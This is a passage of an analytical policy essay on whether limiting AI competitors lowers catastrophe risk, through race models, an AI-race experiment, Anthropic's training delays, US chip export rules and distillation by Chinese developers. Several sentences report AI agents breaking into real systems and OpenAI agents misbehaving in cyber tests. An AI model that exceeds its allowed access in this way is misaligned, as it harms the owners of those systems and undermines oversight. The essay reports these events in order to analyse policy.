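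If all developers shared a blind spot, none of them would catch the others' mistakes there. Rivals check each other best when their errors are independent, but that is also when having more of them adds the most risk. So anyone who defends competition on the grounds that rivals check each other has to accept some of the argument for having fewer competitors.

If only one developer remained, outside evaluators could do some of the checking, but they would have only one possible client. Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, according to The American Conservative. An evaluator with several other clients would risk a smaller share of its income by annoying one that pays $200 million a year. The magazine also questions the independence of METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose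 co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Amodei's sister. Such ties are a reason to want evaluators with different backers, though they don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

### Who gains when rivals disappear

Restriction leaves fewer companies with more power, and critics suspect this is the purpose. Doctorow (2026), in *How an AI moratorium can save AI bosses*, starts from how easily customers can change chatbots. Makers of AI gadgets told him they could switch suppliers with a click. A company that has spent heavily on a model may therefore lose its customers as soon as a rival releases a better one, and then have to spend again.

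Doctorow argues that the companies would like to stop this contest, but competition law forbids them to agree to stop, and Chinese open-weight models would undercut them if they did. A government that fears superintelligence could solve both problems by permitting the agreement and banning the Chinese models. His argument explains why the companies might want a moratorium, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, which he mostly assumes.

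Suppliers are also under more pressure to be honest when customers can leave easily. A deployer that discovers its supplier has concealed a fault can switch to a competitor, but if there is only one provider, it can only complain.

*The Fight Over Open Source AI* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026) discusses what happens if a handful of frontier developers dominate. Ben Horowitz regards open models as critical for security, innovation and competition, and Hugging Face's use of GLM somewhat supports the security claim. But his venture capital firm backs start-ups, so he has an interest in the matter. He held similar views before the current dispute. *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policy the greatest threat to small technology companies.

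This charge is usually called *regulatory capture*, meaning that companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of using fear to obtain rules that only Anthropic could easily meet, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* likens this to drug companies writing approval rules so costly that no cheap generic can reach the market. Joe Lonsdale also warned that fear-driven rules could create an oligopoly, even though he has invested in Anthropic and would profit from its dominance, as Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control?* (2026) reports.

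Anthropic's stock-market listing added to the suspicion. In June, Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that the company had filed confidentially to go public only days before suggesting that a slowdown might benefit the world. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

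Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic's prospectus had already mentioned a delay in October, as a risk for investors, and that no outsider can check the dates. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the day of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy them that day. The blog admits it has no proof that anyone timed these statements. Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that almost any warning would come close to one or the other.

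Self-interest doesn't refute a safety argument. The risk with five independent developers is 41 per cent no matter who calculates it. It is more useful to ask whom a particular rule would burden.

Rules that exempt small firms can still help large ones form a cartel. The standard reply to the charge of regulatory capture is that the rules would bind only the largest developers. According to Tech Trenches, the law Amodei wants would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a start-up that builds products on somebody else's model would have nothing to fear. But The American Conservative cites a precedent from the Great Depression. Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, proposed trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help, and his plan covered only firms with at least 50 employees.

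The threshold also doesn't help a challenger trying to reach the frontier. Suppose compliance costs every frontier developer $50 million a year. Anthropic, which had revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, would take in $50 million in about seven hours. A challenger with annual revenue of $200 million would need three months. A government could remove much of this difference by paying for the tests itself.

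Amodei compares the rules he wants with those for cars, aircraft and medicines. These industries show that companies can prosper under strict safety testing, but they are less reassuring about market concentration, since two manufacturers build nearly all the world's large passenger jets.

A draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress does not fit the charge of regulatory capture well. Tech Trenches reports that the bill would have let the government ask a court to halt a model only if it posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A rule that seldom applies would not keep many newcomers out, though it would also suit a company that does not want its own models halted.

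None of these replies justifies shutting out a rival altogether. A size threshold makes sense for a rule that restricts the leaders, but chip controls and bans on Chinese models restrict only the leaders' competitors, so Doctorow's objection to such bans still applies. In their 2013 draft, Bostrom and colleagues warned of a related danger, that helping powerful groups act together can make matters worse. They gave the example of a mafia cartel that society would prefer to see fall apart.

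Public ownership would answer part of the objection. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) argues that democratic oversight could make the most important models open and answerable to the public, and replace commercial competition with scientific cooperation. The profits from excluding competitors would no longer go to a private company. But a single public developer could still misjudge a dangerous system, with no domestic rival to point out the mistake.

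## Does a larger lead over rivals make a developer more careful?

The calculations about the unilateralist's curse assumed that each developer's chance of making a dangerous mistake was fixed. The main argument for restriction depends on that chance falling as a developer's lead grows. Game theorists have built models in which it does, but there is much less evidence that people and companies behave this way.

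### A race in which every team knows its own risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

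A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e stands for *enmity*. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster. A larger μ means skill matters more compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, a team that drops every precaution can make up for the largest possible gap in capability, but if μ is 10, it can make up only a tenth of that gap.

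In the simplest case, no team knows how capable anybody is, itself included. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/μ. But in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, which costs it ε/n. The team has no reason to cut further once the gain equals the cost, which happens at

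s = μ/(en)

as long as μ is smaller than en. If μ is larger, every team takes full precautions.

With μ and e both equal to 1, five teams each choose a safety level of one fifth, and the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. Removing one of the five teams lowers the risk only to 75 per cent, and with two teams it is 50 per cent. A single team gains nothing from haste, so it takes every precaution. Extra rivals make a team less likely to win without reducing safety, so it has less to lose by reducing it, while the gain from doing so stays the same.

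The size of the lead affects the leader's choice of safety level when all the teams know one another's capabilities. Let Δ be the gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must lower its own safety to just under s − Δ, and its payoff is then the same amount. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − e)s. The runner-up stays back as long as (1 − e)s is at least s − Δ, which means that s can be no higher than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is larger than e.

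This result favours restriction, because holding back the runner-up widens the lead and lowers the risk of disaster in direct proportion. With e = 1, the risk is 80 per cent at a lead of 0.2, 50 per cent at 0.5, and zero at 1.

However, only the lead over the runner-up matters. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports Amodei's view that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind. If Amodei is right, the runner-up is American, and chip controls on China do not change the lead (Δ).

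The e in the formula is also the runner-up's enmity, which a restriction may increase. Suppose chip controls widen a lead from 0.2 to 0.3, but the restricted country sees them as an attack and its enmity rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The leader's safety stays at one third.

By the formula, halving enmity does as much for safety as doubling the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies one way to lower enmity, a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives half of its profits to causes that every company values as much as its own gain, the effective enmity halves.

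Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk can be lower when teams don't know one another's capabilities or their own. Teams that learn they are close in capability have a strong reason to skimp on safety. With μ and e at 1, the risk with five teams is 80 per cent if nobody knows anyone's capability and about 83 per cent if everybody knows everyone's. With two teams, the figures are 50 and 67 per cent.

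This ignorance is about who is good at building AI. Every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, so a team that chooses a safety level of 0.2 knowingly accepts an 80 per cent chance of disaster if it wins. The finding therefore does not imply that it is harmless for deployers to be ignorant of what their systems can do.

Having fewer teams doesn't always help either. If each team knows only its own capability, only the weak ones take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many others. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the risk is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

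### Adding ignorance of the risk

We can add deployers' ignorance to the model by assuming that every team's true safety is 30 per cent below what it believes. Five teams that each believe their safety level is 0.2 then have a true level of 0.14. With μ and e at 1 and capabilities unknown, the risks of disaster are as follows.

| Number of teams | Teams overrate their safety | Teams judge it correctly |
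|---|---|---|
| Five | 86% | 80% |
| Two | 65% | 50% |
| One | 30% | 0% |

Removing all the rivals cuts the risk from 86 to 30 per cent even if the remaining team knows no more than before, so restriction can make up for a great deal of ignorance here. The remaining 30 per cent is there because the team takes every precaution it knows of, but some of them do not work. Removing the ignorance while five teams are still racing lowers the risk only to 80 per cent.

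A government probably cannot remove four out of five rivals. Removing one lowers the risk from 86 to 82.5 per cent, a smaller reduction than the teams would achieve by judging their safety correctly.

Each remedy works better when the other is present. Better knowledge lowers the risk by 6 percentage points with five teams, 15 with two and 30 with one. Going from five teams to two lowers it by 21 points if the teams are ignorant and by 30 if they are not. Success needs both care and knowledge, so their effects multiply, and a team that is about to drop most of its precautions gains little from knowing how to take them.

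The multiplication assumes that either fault alone is enough to cause a disaster. Some accidents may need both, as the Hugging Face attack perhaps did. Suppose a team is too hurried 80 per cent of the time when there are five teams and 50 per cent of the time when there are two. It is ignorant 30 per cent of the time, and has an accident only when it is both hurried and ignorant. The risk is then 24 per cent with five teams and 15 per cent with two. In this case the remedies are substitutes, because each lowers the risk by less when the other is already in place. Curing the ignorance lowers the risk by 24 points with five teams but only 15 with two, and once the ignorance is cured, removing rivals does not lower the risk at all.

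The table also depends on the assumption that ignorance removes the same share of safety however careful a team is. If ignorance instead removed a fixed amount, such as 10 points for a badly configured network, better knowledge would add 10 points however many teams there were. If a team that took more care also learned more, restricting competitors would also reduce some of the ignorance.

The level of enmity between the teams matters most. When it is 0.5 instead of 1, two teams already take full precautions, and the only remaining risk is the 30 per cent that comes from ignorance. Removing the rival would not reduce that risk, but better knowledge would eliminate it.

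What the teams learn also matters. In this model, teams that found out their precautions were 30 per cent weaker than they thought, but not how to repair them, would carry on exactly as before, because the weakness shrinks the payoffs from winning and from losing in the same proportion. Learning a better method of isolating a test machine, however, would reduce the risk even if they raced just as hard.

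### Luck, resources and the party that falls behind

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the team with the best score always wins, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck affect the result. They call a race *decisive* if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. A performance lead of 0.2 might win 55 per cent of the time in a race that is not very decisive, and 88 per cent of the time in a more decisive one. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because each precaution a team drops improves its chance of winning by more.

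They also find that information about rivals can either raise or lower the risk, because states compete less when they discover they are far apart and cut corners to win when they discover they are close. This supports restricting competitors if the restriction produces a large, visible lead. A restriction that only slows a rival's approach delays the dangerous stage of the race, when the competitors are close.

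It is also doubtful that developers can see how large a lead is, because they keep some of their strongest models in-house. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) accounts for this by including a lag before rivals can observe a firm's internal capabilities. A Chinese developer could think it was close behind when it was not, and an American developer could fear a rival that was a year behind.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources, such as money and chips, between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. *Prizes, Shared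 Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) also finds that each developer races harder when there are more developers.

This supports having fewer firms, but not depriving firms of resources in general. More resources per firm always make AGI arrive sooner. They also raise the risk of catastrophe when there are many firms, but can lower it when there are few, because firms can then put resources into safety as well as speed. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda therefore suggests that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain.

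Chip controls on China deprive a competitor of resources without necessarily removing it. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues vary every firm's resources together, so their result does not apply directly to a policy aimed at one side. The result still raises the possibility that a Chinese developer short of chips would cut back on safety first.

When too many firms compete, they keep racing even if each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A lead offers such a firm little reassurance, because dropping out would not protect it from what the others build.

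The restricted rival matters more in these models than in the earlier one by Armstrong and colleagues, in which only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety affect the risk too, and they find that the race becomes more dangerous as that effect grows. The 2026 break-ins fit their assumption better, since the agents of several companies got into real systems and those companies cannot all have been in the lead.

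Suppose a restriction lowers the leader's yearly risk of causing a disaster from 3 to 2 per cent, but makes the rival desperate and raises its risk from 2 to 3 per cent. The yearly risk that at least one of them causes a disaster stays at about 4.9 per cent.

Theorists disagree about whether falling behind makes a competitor desperate. In older economic models of patent races, competitors that fall behind often invest less. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models races between states, finds that a state that is behind won't use a risky technology before it has caught up, provided the rivalry is moderate or the state is not very capable.

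### What players do when they fall behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested this in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruiting 338 participants online and pairing them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.

Unsafe development also earned more points immediately. It earned 2.4 points instead of 1 against a safe opponent, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had got furthest by the end won 100 points.

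Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had played unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

The researchers had registered their main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 per cent did not play significantly more safely than those facing 60 per cent. Players' general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict how often they chose unsafe development.

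The result in the title comes from exploratory analyses that the researchers ran afterwards. Players who were behind chose unsafe development more often than players who were ahead, but the evidence for this is weak. In one version of the statistical model, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, with a p-value of 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. In another version, which left out the player's first-round choice, the estimate was somewhat smaller and not statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.113.

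Both estimates also apply only when the two players had just chosen safe development. For a player who had just played unsafe against a safe opponent, the first version's coefficients together imply that a longer lead went with slightly more unsafe play. If this holds up, a lead increases caution only in players who were already careful.

The opponent's last move was a much better predictor. In an even race, a player who had just played safe had about 80 per cent higher odds of switching to unsafe if the opponent had just made an unsafe move. The result was clearly significant in both versions. This suggests players worry less about the exact gap than about what the other side is doing. Fernández Domingos and Han warn, though, that each choice depends on the whole history of the game, so these figures do not establish cause and effect.

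The experiment suggests that chip controls could make the leading country more careful, as advocates of restriction hope. But the restricted country would fall behind, and players who fell behind in the experiment took more risks. If the leader then responds to its rival's unsafe moves, it could take more risks too.

The game differs from the real race in ways that matter here. Every pair competed under the same rules, and no player got ahead through restrictions on the other. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everybody. Players could not give up, and those behind could catch up in a few unsafe rounds. A Chinese company with too few chips to catch up might stop trying, as in the older theory, instead of taking risks.

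### A lead as time to spend

Amodei thinks the size of democracies' lead over China limits how cautious they can be. He argued in September 2026 that if they slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will overtake them. He had long accepted this reasoning. In the interview with Schneider, he called the objection that China would pull ahead of a slower America "absolutely correct".

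The argument is sound, but a limit on how far a country can slow down doesn't make it slow down. The argument also shows how little extra time a lead provides. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and cuts its pace by half while China continues at full speed. China gains half a month every month and catches up after 16 months. American developers make eight months' worth of progress in that time, so using up the whole lead gives them eight extra months.

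Amodei hopes for an extra year or two of safety work, but his estimate of the lead over China implies that using all of it would provide only six months to a year. He therefore needs either a much longer lead or a slowdown in China too, which helps explain why he asks for both tighter chip controls and global coordination.

A cautious country would not use up its whole lead by slowing down. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the leader's safety falls to zero as the gap closes. A government that had an eight-month lead and wanted to keep three months in reserve could slow down by only five months, and the pressure to speed up again would be greatest just as its models reached the dangerous level.

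China might also slow down without meaning to. The newsletter mtslive suggests in *America First* that if foreign developers depend heavily on what becomes public through American models, a slowdown by American companies alone could slow everyone and preserve the lead. It admits that this is speculation and calls for measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. If that share were high, American companies could slow down by more than their lead and still stay ahead.

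Qian had found nobody in Washington who could say how large a lead would be enough, and replies that no lead will ever seem large enough. Amodei wants the largest possible lead, but that goal doesn't specify when to stop widening the lead and start using it. Anthropic itself wrote in a 2026 paper that democracies already had a substantial lead in computing power, and urged them not to squander it.

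Qian's explanation is partly psychological. General measures of AI capability have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet many Americans keep saying that China is catching up or winning. She thinks they confuse the frontier with other things China has or wants, such as talent, electricity, data and widespread use of AI.

She answers several of these worries. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to use more of it for computing. Its surveillance data is of limited use because developers in both countries train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet.

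If she is right, tighter chip controls won't make people feel secure in the way that is supposed to make pacing possible. Someone worried about Chinese power stations will still worry if the gap between models grows from eight months to twelve. Correcting the mistaken beliefs would be easier, because the United States may already have the lead it is waiting for.

Qian relies on conversations in Washington and a persuasive account of bad arguments, but she cites no case of a government that reached its target and then moved it. Some of the people she spoke to might accept a definite number if someone proposed one. A law could fix that number in advance, for instance by requiring developers to slow down once independent tests had shown Chinese models to be at least nine months behind for two quarters in a row. Without such a rule, she has good reason to expect officials to keep asking for more.

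### What developers have done with a lead

Anthropic made the link between lead and caution a formal policy in February 2026, when it rewrote the document that governs its safety precautions. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor.

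This is direct evidence that a company without a lead may refuse to stop, which supports the first half of the case for restriction. It doesn't show that a longer lead over China would help, since a pause that also depends on being well ahead of OpenAI and Google will seldom happen. The change also weakened the company's promise to pause, which had not previously depended on a lead.

Anthropic's delay of Mythos is the best example of a developer using a lead to be careful. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company only two weeks ahead would have found this much harder. But Amodei made the claim months later, in defence of his company. Anthropic also delayed only the general release, and a developer can keep building its next model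 while it withholds the current one from the public.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He thinks a leading company can do more to get others to adopt good safety practices, but concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. A company that follows this strategy must first race to get the lead it later plans to use up, and its rivals have to speed up to keep pace.

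In the essay, Amodei announced a six-week delay that moved the start of training for Anthropic's next model from November to January. The delay is mainly meant to protect the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it works, from theft and to improve its alignment. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security faults in its internal systems. It also says it has reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving over 100 more. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay. If so, it's a rare case of a developer slowing down before something went wrong.

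Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's CEO as calling a six-week training delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over OpenAI, but less than a quarter of even a six-month lead over China.

Outsiders cannot check the dates, so they have to take the delay on trust, and only Anthropic will decide when the safety work is good enough. Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that the company did delay something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic had at least recognised a drawback, since it also warned investors in the prospectus that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. Meanwhile, it released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay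 and two more models on 9 November.

Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides what qualifies. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company has committed to checking the 14-day wait or publishing a record of which projects used the model.

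The best outside measurement suggests that Anthropic was speeding up shortly before it announced the delay. METR worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Tech Trenches, which reports the finding, adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Faster progress doesn't prove that a company has become careless, but a leader that has doubled its pace is still moving faster than before, even if it then waits six weeks.

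OpenAI's pauses each followed a discovery about how its models behaved, not a rise in its lead over rivals. It stopped its cyber tests in July after its agents misbehaved. In August it paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September it halted the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Some observers thought at the time that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI.

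So a developer can slow down without a large lead if it learns something alarming about its own systems. OpenAI may also have feared regulators and lawsuits, and it might have waited longer if it had fewer rivals. But in this case OpenAI learned about the danger before it became more careful, while advocates of restriction expect a lead to make a developer more careful first, and that care to produce the knowledge.

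Evidence from two companies over one year cannot settle how much a lead matters, partly because a developer's caution also affects its lead. If Anthropic really gave up months of its advantage by holding back Mythos, a rival that held nothing back would have gained on it. After several such releases, the developer in front could be the one that had waited least. Similarly, in the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, the winners tended to have played unsafe more often than the losers.

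## How far do restrictions hold rivals back?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, yet Chinese developers still release models only months behind the best American ones. Some conclude the controls have failed, while others think the gap would be far smaller without them. Nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with all the chips they wanted, so both sides rely on estimates.

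### Chips and rented computers

Developers need a great deal of computing power, or *compute*, to train AI models and run them for customers, and chip controls limit how much they can get. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says its 2022 and 2023 rules restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips. In December 2024, it added controls on the very fast memory that AI chips need. According to *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, these later rules aimed to delay China's development of advanced AI and weaken its chip industry.

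Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in a data centre abroad. In May 2025 BIS had warned suppliers that providing compute to train models for Chinese companies was a red flag for possible weapons or military-intelligence uses (Mondaq, *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*), but this fell well short of a general ban. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on AI risk, describes renting as Chinese companies' largest source of American compute. Most of the rented machines are in Malaysia and Singapore.

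The rule that took effect on 19 November targets this channel. According to the National Law Review, a licence is required once a data centre provides a Chinese-owned company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip speed. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, which is very few for a frontier developer. The rule combines the totals of linked data centres and covers access through an intermediary. It can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them to serve a Chinese customer above the threshold.

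Sellers now also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a similar requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.

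These restrictions do not amount to a ban. BIS will consider licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and companies have 90 days to work out which existing arrangements need a licence. The effect therefore depends largely on decisions BIS will make in 2027.

American policy has also loosened in places. In January 2026 the government approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, although Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers. The November rule formally withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had already stopped enforcing. The withdrawal also removed a control on exporting the weights of advanced models.

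Chip controls can be working even when a Chinese company produces a good model. A company short of chips can put most of those it has into one important training run and use fewer for experiments or for serving customers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) similarly argues that controls affect a whole industry more easily than a single training run. It concludes that the controls have substantially slowed China by raising its costs, but are not an absolute barrier. It also criticises American officials for taking months to act on warnings about gaps in the rules.

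### Learning from a finished model

Chip controls do not stop distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of somebody else's. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By September, Anthropic had counted nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges, over 151 million of them from Alibaba.

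Copying lets a follower skip expensive trial and error by training directly on another model's successful answers. American developers now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its successes, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives an example of how much a model can gain from distillation, which is training on a stronger model's output. DeepSeek's R1 model, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, scored 79.8 per cent on a difficult mathematics test. After training on R1's output, a model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 per cent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation lets a developer match a stronger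 model with several times less compute, but that this is not enough to make up for a tenfold shortage.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect and block copying. Both companies have measured the effects of their own defences. Anthropic says that, on early evidence, distillers now collect 90 to 99 per cent less data. It expects them to find ways around the new measures, and says the measures might cost it 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue. OpenAI reports that its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent.

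Even a 90 per cent cut in the tokens it obtains might leave a distiller with plenty. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained about 100 billion tokens from Claude, whereas about 4 billion are enough to distil R1. A 90 per cent cut would have left MiniMax with 10 billion, still above that threshold, but a 99 per cent cut would have left it with 1 billion, which is below it. This comparison is rough, because newer skills may need more data than R1's did.

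Hiding a model's reasoning also protects some skills better than others. A customer who asks an AI agent to write software has to see the code, and usually the agent's actions too. ChinaTalk points out that Chinese developers seem to have copied agentic coding most, with about 13 million of the first 16 million exchanges coming from a MiniMax campaign that focused on it. Agentic coding may also be the most important skill for safety, because it helps with both hacking and building the next model.

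A developer can prevent copying more reliably by refusing all access or by limiting its best model to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. But it then loses sales, and defenders who could have used the model do not have it.

American law does not yet settle which copying is acceptable. Anthropic wants Congress to make industrial-scale distillation illegal, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. But developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and the legal research group LawAI reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science policy director, has called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models. Any ban would have to distinguish legitimate distillation from the kind Anthropic wants outlawed.

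### How many months behind is China?

The published estimates differ partly because they compare different things. The table uses ChinaTalk's estimate, the Hindustan Times article, two comparisons by Epoch AI, tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that NDTV reported, and a late-November forecast in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*.

| Source | Gap in months | What it compares |
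|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 on average since 2023, between 4 and 14 | Chinese models and the American frontier, by release date |
| ChinaTalk | About 9 | The same, plus 2 months for models that American companies hold back |
| Epoch AI | 4 on average since January 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, whatever their country |
| AISI, in NDTV | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models |
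| Hindustan Times | 3 to 6 | Chinese and the best American models |
| Tom's Hardware | Up to 9 | A forecast of the effect of new restrictions |

Epoch's seven-month gap is the time between an American model first reaching a certain score and a Chinese model matching it. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that this differs from the time China will need to match today's best American model. That time is harder to estimate because it depends on future chips and methods. Companies also release models intermittently, so one delayed launch can change the measured gap by months.

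The scores are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch's capabilities index, with a range of about 141 to 147. At the bottom of that range it would match OpenAI's o3-mini, released ten months earlier, and at the top it would almost match xAI's Grok 4, released five months earlier. Some models also do better on standard tests than in ordinary use, which makes the gap look smaller than it is.

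Comparing release dates leaves out models that companies have built but not released. If American developers held every new model back three months longer than they do now, a seven-month gap by release date would at first shrink to four months, although nobody's abilities had changed. ChinaTalk adds two months to correct for this, but that figure is the writer's personal estimate.

The nine-month forecast is the least well supported figure in the table, because Tom's Hardware names neither the forecaster nor the method. The article does give some reason to expect the gap to widen somewhat. At the end of November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on a widely used index of AI ability, and the best American model scored 65. However, the index's methods had recently changed, and Chinese models did slightly worse on some of the added tests.

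### What the gap would be without copying

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated how far behind China would be without distillation. As ChinaTalk describes the calculation, the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute, that advantage should give the American developers a lead of about 13 months. IFP then estimated, partly from experiments with DeepSeek's R1, that distillation cuts that lead by 6.5 months.

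The figures fit a simple formula. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, and each doubling of R adds the same number of months, then

lead = 3.25 × log₂ R

because a 16-fold advantage is four doublings and 13 divided by 4 is 3.25. Winning back 6.5 months is worth two doublings, the same as having four times as many chips. By this formula, a restriction that halved Chinese compute would add about three months to the lead. American developers could likewise give up half of their own compute and lose only about three months, which is one reason ChinaTalk thinks the United States can afford to slow down.

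The 13-month delay depends heavily on how fast training becomes more efficient. If a follower's compute stays at one sixteenth of the leader's, it can match a given model once building an equally good one takes one sixteenth as much compute. That takes 13 months if efficiency improves about 13-fold a year. The essay *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the improvement may be as high as 60-fold a year, which would shorten the delay to eight months. A commenter there thinks 60-fold is too high and threefold too low. At threefold, the delay would be two and a half years.

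There is also little evidence on how much of the catching up comes from distillation. ChinaTalk lists other benefits of following, such as buying training data more cheaply after a few months and hearing which techniques work, and estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow at all. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, thinks distillation is oversold and far from the main driver of Chinese progress. Chan told a congressional committee that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent, and that Chinese researchers have made real innovations of their own. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that the first three distillation campaigns Anthropic exposed had very mixed effects.

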